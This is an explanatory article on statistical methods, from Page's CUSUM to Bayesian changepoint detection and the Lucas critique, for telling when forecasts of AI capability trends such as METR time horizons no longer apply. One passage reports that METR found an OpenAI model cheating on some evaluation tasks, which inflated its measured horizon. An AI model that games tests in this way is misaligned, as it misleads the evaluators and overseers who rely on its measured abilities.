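# How to detect that a forecasting model of AI progress no longer applies

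## What it means for an AI forecasting model to stop applying

A forecasting model of AI progress is a formula fitted to past data and extended into the future. It may predict the test score of next year's best AI system, the error of a system trained with ten times the computing power, or the growth of research output once AI does part of the research. People act on these forecasts. Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that many leading AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measured capabilities. Capability forecasts therefore help developers estimate when those safeguards must be ready.

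A formula that fits past data closely can still mislead, because the fit reflects the conditions that produced the data. Forecasters also lack a long track record to rely on. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field does not have the resolved forecasts it would need to check its calibration. Forecasters must instead judge from incoming data whether the old conditions still hold, which is harder.

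In this field, "model" can mean an AI model, which is a trained system such as OpenAI's GPT-5, or a forecasting model, which is the formula used to predict AI progress.

### Two measures of capability

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which a model is equally likely to succeed or fail. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works alone; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the AI can do any two-hour intellectual job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier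 AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are closer to those of a capable newcomer than of someone who already knows the project.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for an AI model's general capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computes it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring rule. When several AI models have taken the same two benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare their scores to tell which benchmark is harder, and enough of these comparisons put every benchmark and AI model on one scale. The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary because Epoch AI chose to set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded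 to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

### Three kinds of forecasting model

The simplest kind of forecasting model is a trend line through capability scores, with the calendar as its only input. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, fits one to the best AI models at each date. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Extending the line for three years adds 1.65 units, or about one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This assumes that all the causes of progress together will keep raising scores at the same rate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast leaves out what drives the trend.

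A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts an AI model's error from its size, data or computing power. Ho and colleagues fitted a close relative of one, with capability in place of error, to three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the training recipe stays the same, and capability rises by a constant amount each time training computation grows tenfold. That amount averaged 0.39 units. What must stay constant here is the recipe. The estimate was 0.46 units for Llama 2 and only 0.28 for Llama 3.1, so someone who carried the Llama 2 formula over to the next recipe would have expected far too much from extra computing power. (Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure, which they could not explain, but found no good reason to drop it.)

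Economic growth models describe how inputs such as labour, capital and computing power combine into output, and how some of that output feeds later growth. Kwa (2026) used part of such a model to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have risen eightfold. Under standard economic assumptions about how coding combines with other work, Kwa found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result depends on the assumed rule for combining the inputs, and on each line of code being as good and as concise as before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR reject the assumptions and the conclusion.

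The valid regime of a forecasting model is the range of conditions under which its fitted relationship predicts new data within its stated error. A model with no stated error has no testable regime, because any miss can be attributed to chance.

Forecasters can test how far a trend extends by predicting data they left out of the fit. Kwa and colleagues did this backwards in time. They found that the time horizon doubled every 191 days when they fitted only data from 2023–2025, and every 212 days when they fitted the full record from 2019. The similar rates are decent evidence that the trend held back to 2019, but much weaker evidence that it will hold until 2030.

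### Reading the gap between forecast and result

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a log scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal factors, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten to twenty, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. A residual is the gap between an observed value and the forecasting model's value for it. Doublings are a convenient unit for residuals on a log scale. If the line is at two hours when a new AI model reaches four, the residual is one doubling.

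Two kinds of interval are easy to mix up. A confidence interval is a range for something the fit estimates, such as the slope of the line. The 95% version comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For the 212-day doubling time, Kwa and colleagues give 171 to 249 days. A prediction interval is a range for a single new observation, and it is always wider, because an individual AI model can land off the line even when the forecaster knows the line exactly. For a straight line fitted to *n* AI models, with errors that are independent and equally large, the standard error of a prediction for date *t* is

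$$s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where *s* is the typical size of a residual, the *tᵢ* are the release dates in the fit and *t̄* is their average. The 1 under the root is the scatter of the new AI model itself. Without it, the formula gives the standard error of the line. More data shrinks the second term, while the third grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

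Both intervals assume that the regime continues. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to estimate when AI would handle month-long software tasks, and got an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from possible changes to the trend and from the difference between test tasks and real work.

### How a forecasting model can fail

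A level shift is a single jump, after which growth continues at the old slope. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of growth, and it causes much larger errors in long forecasts. Starting from an AI model with a 39-minute horizon, Kwa and colleagues put month-long tasks 4.8 years away. That date would slip by 0.6 years if the true horizons were all half as long, but by another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long. Both kinds of change can also happen at once. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found, on three of four measures, both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

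The trend line can stay right on average while the scatter around it changes. If new AI models begin to land twice as far from the line, on both sides, the central forecast still holds but the old prediction interval is too narrow, and a forecaster who keeps using it will often mistake ordinary scatter for a break in the trend. Some of this extra scatter comes from measurement. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons for the latest AI models are much noisier than those of 2025, because the test contains few very long tasks and the time humans need for many of those is estimated rather than measured.

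Sometimes a measure of AI progress fails while progress continues. A benchmark is saturated when the best AI models solve most of even its hardest items, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. As a benchmark saturates, scores level off near the maximum, which can look just like a slowdown in AI progress.

A measure can also keep rising smoothly while it becomes a worse guide to what people care about. This can happen when developers train for the benchmark, or when progress is concentrated in work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises reporting on an example from a METR update of November 2026. AI models kept improving on tasks with automatic checks, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its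 staff judged none of the designs useful. A forecasting model could therefore fit progress on automatically checked tasks perfectly and still be wrong about the automation of research.

The causes of progress can change too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. In that case, the slope changed along with the cause. But if growth in computing power slowed while better algorithms made up the difference, the trend line would stay straight and every residual would look ordinary. The forecast would still be right, but forecasters could not assume that the new cause would last as long as the old one. They cannot detect this kind of change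 from residuals alone, so they have to track the inputs as well.

### Why one surprising result proves little

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best AI model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was released two and a half months after it and had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The low end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the high end is far above the forecast for December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but still concluded that the forecast had been too low.

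The scoring rule can affect a measurement more than statistical noise does. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

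But if the measurement is sound and the new AI model really is well above the trend line, the cause could be a level shift, a steeper slope, wider scatter or an unusually good AI model on an unchanged trend. We can only tell these explanations apart by measuring later AI models, and we can calculate how long that takes with simple arithmetic.

If the time horizon starts doubling every 4 months instead of every 7, then after *m* months it will be *m*/4 − *m*/7 doublings ahead of the old trend. The gap grows by about 0.11 doublings per month.

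| Months since the change | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.8× | 2.8× | 0.64 |
| 12 | 3.3× | 8× | 1.3 |
| 24 | 10.8× | 64× | 2.6 |

A factor of 3.3 is hard to distinguish from a factor of 8 if single AI models typically scatter around their trend by a factor of two. After six months the gap between the two scenarios is smaller than that scatter, and after a year it is only slightly larger. Scatter of roughly this size is realistic. When METR (2026) re-measured 14 AI models on an enlarged set of tasks, individual horizons fell by as much as 57% and rose by as much as 55%.

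A forecaster who decides anyway risks false alarms and late detection. The false alarm rate is how often a test signals a break when none has happened, and the detection delay is the time between a break and the signal. If the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one doubling, a forecaster could announce a speed-up whenever a new AI model lands above the midpoint between the two lines. At six months, this rule gives a false alarm 37% of the time and misses a real speed-up equally often. At a year, both figures are still 26%. Waiting for a residual of two doublings above the old line cuts false alarms to about 2%, but one AI model tested a year after a real speed-up would then trigger the alarm only 24% of the time.

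Using four AI models at the one-year mark would reduce the midpoint rule's error to about 10% if their errors were independent. They are not, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every time horizon at once. However, an error that raises all the horizons equally does not change the slope of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human task times included. A systematic error in those times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

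Testing for a change of slope across many AI models is therefore the better method, but detecting a change quickly still means accepting false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months. On simulated data with no speed-up, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

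## Statistical tests for a change in trend, 1954 to 2007

Factory inspectors, and soon after them economists, developed most of the tests that a forecaster of AI progress can use today to detect a change in trend. Some of these tests check a finished data set for a break, while others run continuously as new data arrive.

All of these tests turn the data into a single number and signal a break when that number exceeds a critical value. A higher critical value means fewer false alarms but also less power, which is the chance of detecting a real break.

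### Page's cumulative sum

A machine that slips slightly out of adjustment makes parts that are each only a little wrong, so no single measurement looks alarming. In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed adding up the small errors. The method is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. To watch for an upward change, the inspector starts at zero and updates the sum after each observation:

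$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+r_i-k)$$

Here *rᵢ* is the residual of the *i*th observation and *k* is an allowance subtracted at each step. The method signals a change when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. While the old process continues, residuals average zero, so subtracting the allowance keeps bringing the sum back to zero. After a lasting upward shift larger than *k*, the sum climbs. A second sum with the signs reversed detects downward shifts. The method assumes that the inspector knows the old process exactly and that the errors are independent.

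The allowance depends on the size of the shift that the inspector wants to catch. According to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, a chart whose allowance is half the size of a lasting shift detects that shift faster on average than any other chart with equally rare false alarms. Once the allowance is chosen, the threshold determines how rare false alarms are. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports an average of 465 observations between false alarms for a chart with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five. A factory can take that many measurements in a day, but if one AI model appears every two months, they would take 77 years. The same chart needs about ten observations, or 20 months at that rate, to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

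In the speed-up from the previous section, the time horizon starts doubling every 4 months instead of every 7. Suppose a new AI model appears every two months and lands exactly on the new trend. Each residual is then 0.214 doublings larger than the one before. With an allowance of 0.25 doublings and a threshold of 2, the sum changes as follows.

| Months since the change | Residual | Residual minus allowance | Cumulative sum |
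|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.214 | −0.036 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.429 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 6 | 0.643 | 0.393 | 0.571 |
| 8 | 0.857 | 0.607 | 1.179 |
| 10 | 1.071 | 0.821 | 2.000 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth release, ten months after the change, when the latest AI model is only about one doubling above the old line. Waiting for a single residual of two doublings would take 20 months.

Noise makes the alarm much less reliable. With the previous section's scatter of one doubling, the total of five residuals has a standard deviation of 2.2 doublings, which is more than the threshold. The alarm could come at the second release or well into the second year, and it would often come when nothing had changed. The table below uses a standard approximation for the time between false alarms and assumes independent, normally distributed scatter of one doubling.

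| Threshold, in doublings | Average time between false alarms | Delay without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 releases (3 years) | 10 months |
| 4 | 77 releases (13 years) | 14 months |
| 6.5 | about 330 releases (55 years) | 18 months |

Measuring more precisely helps more than raising the threshold. If the scatter were half a doubling, the threshold of 2 would give about 340 releases between false alarms, with no extra delay.

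Even without noise, an alarm doesn't tell the forecaster whether the slope has changed. If the forecaster's line has a doubling time of 7 months but the true doubling time was always 6.5, the small error accumulates and sets off the alarm after about four years. A one-off jump of one doubling also sets it off, at the third release.

### Chow's test for a known date

Economists usually start with a finished data set and a date when they suspect the trend changed, such as the start of an oil crisis or the passage of a new law. For AI progress, the date might be the release of the first reasoning model. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for this case in 1960.

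The analyst fits one line to all the data and adds up the squared residuals, which gives *SSE*. Next, the analyst fits separate lines before and after the suspected date and adds up the squared residuals from both, which gives *SSE*₁₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

$$F=\frac{(SSE-SSE_{12})/k}{SSE_{12}/(n-m)}$$

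Here *n* is the number of observations, *k* is the number of coefficients that may change (two for a line, its level and slope), and *m* is the number of coefficients in the split fit (four).

Suppose that fitting one line to data on 20 AI models gives an *SSE* of 20, and fitting two lines gives 12.8. Then *F* is (7.2/2)/(12.8/16), or 4.5. The critical value for a 5% false alarm rate is 3.63, so the analyst declares a break. The break could be a jump, a change in slope or both. To test for a change in slope alone, the analyst has to make the two lines meet at the suspected date, which leaves only one coefficient, the slope, free to change.

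The formula assumes independent errors with the same scatter before and after the date. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends the Wald test, a variant that allows the scatter to differ. Every variant still has a more basic weakness, because the analyst must choose the date without using the data. An analyst who looks at a plot, picks the point where the trend seems to bend and then runs Chow's test will find far too many breaks.

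### Brown, Durbin and Evans: predicting each point from the earlier ones

Brown, Durbin and Evans (1975) removed the need for a date. Their test replays history. The analyst fits a line to the first few observations, predicts the next one, records the error, adds that observation to the fit and repeats. Early predictions rest on little data and miss by more, so the analyst divides each error by the square-root factor in the prediction interval from the previous section:

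$$w_j=\frac{y_j-\hat y_j}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{j-1}+\frac{(t_j-\bar t)^2}{\sum_{i<j}(t_i-\bar t)^2}}}$$

The prediction *ŷⱼ* and the average date *t̄* use only the observations before the *j*th. If the line is stable and the errors are independent and normal, these recursive residuals are independent too, with equal scatter. Their running total, divided by the estimated scatter *s*, then wanders around zero. For a line fitted to *N* observations and a 5% false alarm rate, the analyst declares a break if the total ever leaves the band

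$$\pm\,0.948\left(\sqrt{N-2}+\frac{2(j-2)}{\sqrt{N-2}}\right)$$

With 20 AI models, the band widens from about 4 at the start to 12 at the end, so late breaks are very hard to detect. If the last four AI models were each two standard deviations above the predicted value, they would add only 8 to the total.

Tests of this type, which never fit a break explicitly, can also miss large breaks. Casini and Perron (2018) warn in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that such tests can lose power as the break grows. An unmodelled break inflates the estimate of ordinary scatter, and the test divides by that estimate.

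### Andrews's search over all dates

The obvious way to test for a break at an unknown date is to run Chow's test at every possible date and keep the largest test statistic. Economists had this idea by 1960 but lacked the right critical values until *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) provided them.

Searching many dates for a break requires a larger critical value than testing one date, because each extra date is another chance to mistake noise for a break. Neighbouring dates split the data almost identically, so their test results are correlated, and multiplying the false alarm rate for one date by the number of dates would overstate the rate for the whole search. Andrews (1993) derived the distribution of the largest test statistic when there is no break. The corrected table in Andrews (2003) shows how much larger the critical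 value must be to keep the false alarm rate at 5%.

| Dates searched | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
|---|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 70% of the sample | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% of the sample | 9.71 | 12.80 |

An analyst who searched the middle 70% of a long, stable series for a break but used the critical value for a single date would find one more than a third of the time. In the example with 20 AI models, *F* was 4.5 with two coefficients, which is 9.0 on the scale of this table. That exceeds the critical value for a date chosen in advance, but not the one for the best date out of many.

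Even the larger critical values are too small for many real data sets. Hansen tested a forecasting equation for US economic growth, using about 200 quarters of data and letting seven coefficients change. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% critical value of 26.72. Andrews's theory gave a *p*-value of 0.008, meaning a 0.8% chance of a statistic at least this large if there was no break. Hansen then simulated many artificial series with the same inputs and similar noise but no break, and ran the whole search on each one. More than 10% of them produced a statistic as large as the real one. The apparently strong evidence for a break came mostly from applying large-sample theory to too small a sample.

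Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, recommend a similar remedy, simulating new critical values for each sample. This is close to essential for trends in AI progress because the samples are tiny and Andrews's table assumes that the inputs do not drift over time. A trend line violates that assumption because its input is time itself.

The same search can find a change in scatter if the analyst squares the residuals and tests whether the average of the squares has changed. In Hansen's growth data, this test showed that the variance fell from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983, and the result remained clear when checked by simulation. This was the only change that the data strongly supported, and testing the growth equation alone would have missed it.

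Knowing that a break happened is easier than knowing when it happened. For the doubtful break in growth, one common method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another method, designed to stay reliable when breaks are small, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, when the data end.

### Breaks near the end of the sample

Andrews's search leaves out the first and last parts of the sample, usually 15% at each end, because a line fitted to two or three points is nearly worthless. With 20 AI models, the search cannot detect a break in the last three. Yet Hansen points out that forecasters care most about the latest data.

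Andrews proposed a separate test for this case in 2003. The analyst takes the last few residuals and measures how much of a pattern they contain:

$$S=\hat e_2'X_2(X_2'X_2)^{-1}X_2'\hat e_2$$

Here *ê*₂ holds the recent residuals and *X*₂ the matching inputs, which for a trend line are a constant and the dates. *S* is large when the recent data points lie consistently above or below the line or slope away from it. The analyst computes the same quantity for every earlier block of the same length, and the *p*-value is the share of those blocks with an equal or larger value. The test does not assume normal errors, because it uses the past data to estimate how large *S* gets by chance.

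With few data points, though, there are few blocks to compare. If there are 16 older AI models and 4 new ones, for example, there are only 13 earlier blocks, so the *p*-value can fall below 5% only if the newest block ranks above all of them. Even without a break, that would happen about one time in 14, a false alarm rate of about 7%.

### Bai and Perron's multiple breaks

A test for one break may find none if the series breaks more than once. For example, if growth speeds up and later returns to its old rate, no single split separates the data well.

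Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to any number of breaks in 1998. For a trend, their method fits a separate line in each segment and picks the break dates that make the total of the squared residuals as small as possible. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, solved this with dynamic programming, which builds the best answer for a long series from the best answers for shorter ones:

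$$V_j(t)=\min_{s<t}\left[V_{j-1}(s)+SSR(s+1,t)\right]$$

*Vⱼ(t)* is the smallest total for the first *t* observations with *j* breaks, and *SSR*(*s*+1, *t*) is the sum of squared residuals for a single line through observations *s*+1 to *t*. A series of 60 observations has at most 1,830 possible segments. Once the computer has fitted them all, allowing more breaks adds very little computation.

To choose the number of breaks, the analyst can test one break against none, then two against one, and continue until a test finds no additional break. Casini and Perron caution that this procedure often stops too early. They recommend starting with a test that computes a result for each number of breaks up to a limit, usually five, and uses the largest. This test has almost as much power as one designed for the true number of breaks.

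The most natural way for AI progress to speed up is for the trend to change slope without a jump. *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik, 2022) shows that the 2003 algorithm cannot handle this case, because it fits a break in the level along with the break in the slope, so the lines do not meet. Doornik's replacement moves one break at a time until no move improves the fit. But when a series has two slope changes and the analyst looks for only one, the search can still settle on a date when the slope did not change.

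### Short samples and correlated errors

Tests for a break in trend are most misleading when errors carry over from one observation to the next, because a run of errors on the same side of the trend line looks just like a change in the trend. Such errors are likely with AI models, since successive releases from one developer share training methods and data.

Doornik measured how often the tests gave false alarms by simulating series of 100 observations with a straight trend and no break. Each test was for a change in slope and should have given a false alarm 5% of the time.

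| Share of each error that carries over | Bai–Perron test, uncorrected | With a standard correction | Doornik's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 23% | 3% |
| 1 | 98% | 47% | 11% |

The uncorrected test is useful only when the errors are independent, and the usual correction makes it usable only when the correlation between successive errors is moderate. Doornik's test, which also looks for a jump in the changes from one observation to the next, does much better, but it isn't reliable under every pattern of errors. With a more complicated form of correlation, it gave almost no false alarms at some settings and too many at another.

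Even a test that controls false alarms misses more breaks when errors carry over from one observation to the next. Doornik simulated series whose slope changed halfway through by half a standard deviation of the random shocks per observation. With 60 observations and independent errors, the new test found the break 100% of the time. That fell to 91% when half of each error carried over, and to 37% when nine-tenths did. Doubling the sample to 120 observations raised the 37% to 75%. With 60 observations and nine-tenths carry-over, the test for a second break succeeded only 11% of the time.

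AI forecasters rarely have sixty observations, and the speed-up in the worked example is less than half as steep relative to the noise. Suppose the forecaster knows the old line and the date of the change exactly, and the scatter is normal and independent with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best possible test with a 5% false alarm rate would then detect the speed-up 20% of the time after three new AI models, 65% after six and 92% after eight. At one release every two months, eight models take 16 months. Real tests will take longer because they also have to estimate the old line and the date.

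### Monitoring while data arrive

Forecasters usually test more than once, because each new AI model is a reason to test again. Repeating the test raises the false alarm rate for much the same reason as searching over dates does. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, published by the Bank of England, explains the problem for inflation data. A test at the 5% significance level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm if the bank runs it once, but if the bank repeats it every period, it will eventually get a false alarm.

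Repeating a test even a few times raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst tests after every observation whether the average of pure noise differs from zero, using all the data so far and a 5% critical value. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) proved in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an analyst who repeats ordinary break tests indefinitely will find a nonexistent break with probability one.

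The proof uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running total of random noise strays from zero. The total's typical size grows with the square root of the number of observations, but the total will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of that size. A test that keeps its critical value at a fixed number of standard errors will therefore signal a change at some point, even if none has occurred.

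Chu and colleagues therefore used boundaries that keep widening. Suppose that monitoring starts after *n* observations and that the running total of standardised residuals includes everything from the first observation on. A boundary that holds the false alarm rate to about 5% over the entire future is

$$\sqrt{t\left(7.78+\ln\frac{t}{n}\right)}$$

where *t* is the number of observations so far. At the start of monitoring, the total must reach 2.8 standard errors instead of the usual 2. By the time there are ten times as many observations, it must reach 3.2.

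This is a much stronger guarantee than Page's, because a CUSUM chart with a fixed threshold always gives a false alarm eventually. But it makes detection slower. In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the delay depends on the size of the change, its size relative to the noise, and when it happens. A break long after monitoring began takes longer to detect because the boundary is wider and more noise has accumulated. For AI forecasts, I think Page's tradeoff usually makes more sense, because a false alarm every decade or so does a forecaster little harm, while an extra six months of delay may do a lot.

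### Adams and MacKay's running probability of a change

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that calculates a probability, unlike the tests above, which give a yes or no. The method tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change, and updates the probability of every possible run length after each new observation.

The forecaster first has to state how often changes happen. If they come once every *λ* observations on average, at no predictable time, the chance of a change at each step is *H* = 1/*λ*. For each possible run length *r*, the forecaster then calculates *π*, the probability of the new observation given only the data in that run. The run either continues or ends:

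$$P(r_t=r_{t-1}+1,\,x_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1},\,x_{1:t-1})\,\pi\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t=0,\,x_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_{t-1},\,x_{1:t-1})\,\pi\,H$$

Dividing these values by their total over all run lengths turns them into probabilities. When a long run predicts new data badly, its probability falls and the probabilities of shorter runs rise.

Suppose that three AI models in a row each land two doublings above a well-established trend line, with scatter of one doubling. The forecaster expects a jump once every 24 releases, or four years, with a typical size of two doublings up or down. The probability that a jump has happened is 9% after the first AI model, 38% after the second and 79% after the third. If the forecaster expected a jump only once in 20 years, the probability after the third would be 42%. With so few data points, the probability depends heavily on how often the forecaster expects jumps,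 an assumption that the data can barely test.

The method also forecasts by averaging the predictions from all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. Just after a likely change, most of the weight is on short runs with little data, so the prediction interval widens without anyone having to declare a break.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, three years of daily stock returns, and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated changes lined up with visible jumps between layers of rock. They don't report false alarm rates or detection delays, and all three series are far longer than any record of AI capabilities.

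The basic version also assumes that observations within a run scatter around a constant level, and that values after a change are independent of those before it. A trend in AI progress breaks both assumptions. Forecasters can deal with the first by fitting a line within each run. The second is harder to fix, because a speed-up starts from the level that AI has already reached, and a method that ignores this needs results from more AI models to estimate the new line.

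## Why economic forecasts fail and how the failure is detected

Economic forecasts that fail badly tend to be roughly right for years and then miss in the same direction several times in a row. The tests in the previous section can show that a relationship has changed, but not why it changed or what the forecaster should do next. Economists have worked on both questions since the 1970s, and much of what they learned applies to trends in AI.

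### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised how economists used statistical models to advise governments. They estimated from past data how people respond to a tax cut, for example, and then used the estimate to compare untried policies. But people act partly on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, so estimates made under the old policy no longer hold. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

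One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that companies expect the credit to last forever. A company that delays a purchase by a year then loses little, because the credit will still be there. If the company expects the credit to disappear, waiting costs it the whole credit, so it buys now. In Lucas's model, the true effect of switching the credit on, divided by the standard estimate, is

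$$\frac{1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)}{r+\delta}$$

where *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *δ* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. The chance that an existing credit survives into the next year is *p*, and the chance that the government introduces one if there is none now is *q*. For a permanent credit, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the ratio is 1 and the standard estimate is right. Lucas took *r* as 0.14 and *δ* as 0.15. If the credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, the ratio is about 4.5. If it comes and goes every year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas expected these figures to be somewhat smaller in a model where companies take longer than a year to adjust, but the standard estimate would still be several times too low.

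Lucas applied the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. In his version, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each seller mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product:

$$\text{output above trend}=b\times(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation})$$

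While average inflation stays at 2%, expected inflation is constant, and the data show a stable relationship between inflation and output. Suppose the government then raises average inflation to 6% to get more output. Sellers come to expect 6%, and output returns to its trend. An economist who kept the old constant would then overpredict output by 4*b* every year.

Neri, Conflitti and Lin (2026), in *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve*, found that euro-area firms began to adjust their prices much more often during the inflation of 2021–22. This temporarily steepened the Phillips curve, which had long been flat. A forecaster who relied on the flat curve would have underestimated how strongly prices respond to a change in demand.

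The trend in AI capabilities also depends on people's decisions, such as how much developers spend on computing power and which skills they train models for. The Lucas critique is therefore a serious problem for anyone who uses the trend to predict the effects of a new law that changes those decisions. It matters less for a forecast of the next three months. Lucas wrote that the argument is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting.

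### Why a shift in the mean does so much damage

According to Rossi's *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021), the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that the changes that harm forecasts most are location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average level of a series.

A few lines of algebra show why. Many economic models pull their forecasts back towards a long-run mean *μ*:

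$$\hat y_{t+1}=\mu+\rho\,(y_t-\mu)$$

Here *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of today's deviation from the mean that lasts into the next period. Suppose that the true mean moves to *μ*\* while the forecaster keeps using *μ*. The new data then follow

$$y_{t+1}=\mu^*+\rho\,(y_t-\mu^*)+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where *ε* is random noise. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives the error:

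$$y_{t+1}-\hat y_{t+1}=(1-\rho)(\mu^*-\mu)+\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The term (1 − *ρ*)(*μ*\* − *μ*) doesn't depend on the latest data, so its sign and size stay the same in every period until someone re-estimates the mean. For a forecast *h* periods ahead, the average error is larger, at (1 − *ρʰ*)(*μ*\* − *μ*).

For example, suppose that average inflation moves from 2% to 6% and that half of any deviation from the average remains a quarter later. On average, forecasts for the next quarter will be 2 percentage points too low, and forecasts for a year ahead will be 3.75 points too low. High inflation raises the year-ahead forecast only a little, because the formula implies that nearly all of the deviation will be gone by then.

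A change in *ρ* harms the forecasts much less if the mean stays the same. The error is (*ρ*\* − *ρ*)(*y* − *μ*) plus noise, where *ρ*\* is the new value. This error is positive about as often as it is negative, because the series moves above and below its mean. The forecasts become less accurate, but they aren't consistently too high or too low.

For a trend in AI capabilities, the relevant mean is the average growth rate. After the speed-up in the previous section, a forecaster who extends the old trend line falls another 0.214 doublings behind with each release. If the forecaster instead adds the old growth rate to the latest time horizon, the error stops accumulating, but each forecast is still 0.214 doublings too low on average.

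### Three failures of central-bank forecasts

The US Federal Reserve's staff and the private economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters both underestimated inflation in the 1970s, when oil prices repeatedly jumped. After 1980 both overestimated it for two decades. Yet the usual test for bias found nothing wrong. It fits the equation

$$\text{forecast error}=\alpha+\beta\times\text{forecast}+\text{noise}$$

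to the whole record and checks whether *α* and *β* are both zero. Rossi obtained *p*-values of 0.81 for the Federal Reserve and 0.80 for the survey, which is no evidence of bias at all. The errors of the two periods had cancelled out. Rossi then ran the same test on one stretch of the record after another, took the largest result, and used a critical value that allows for the search. Both sets of forecasts failed at the 5% level. Forecasters who check only their average error over the whole record can therefore overlook many years of errors in the same direction.

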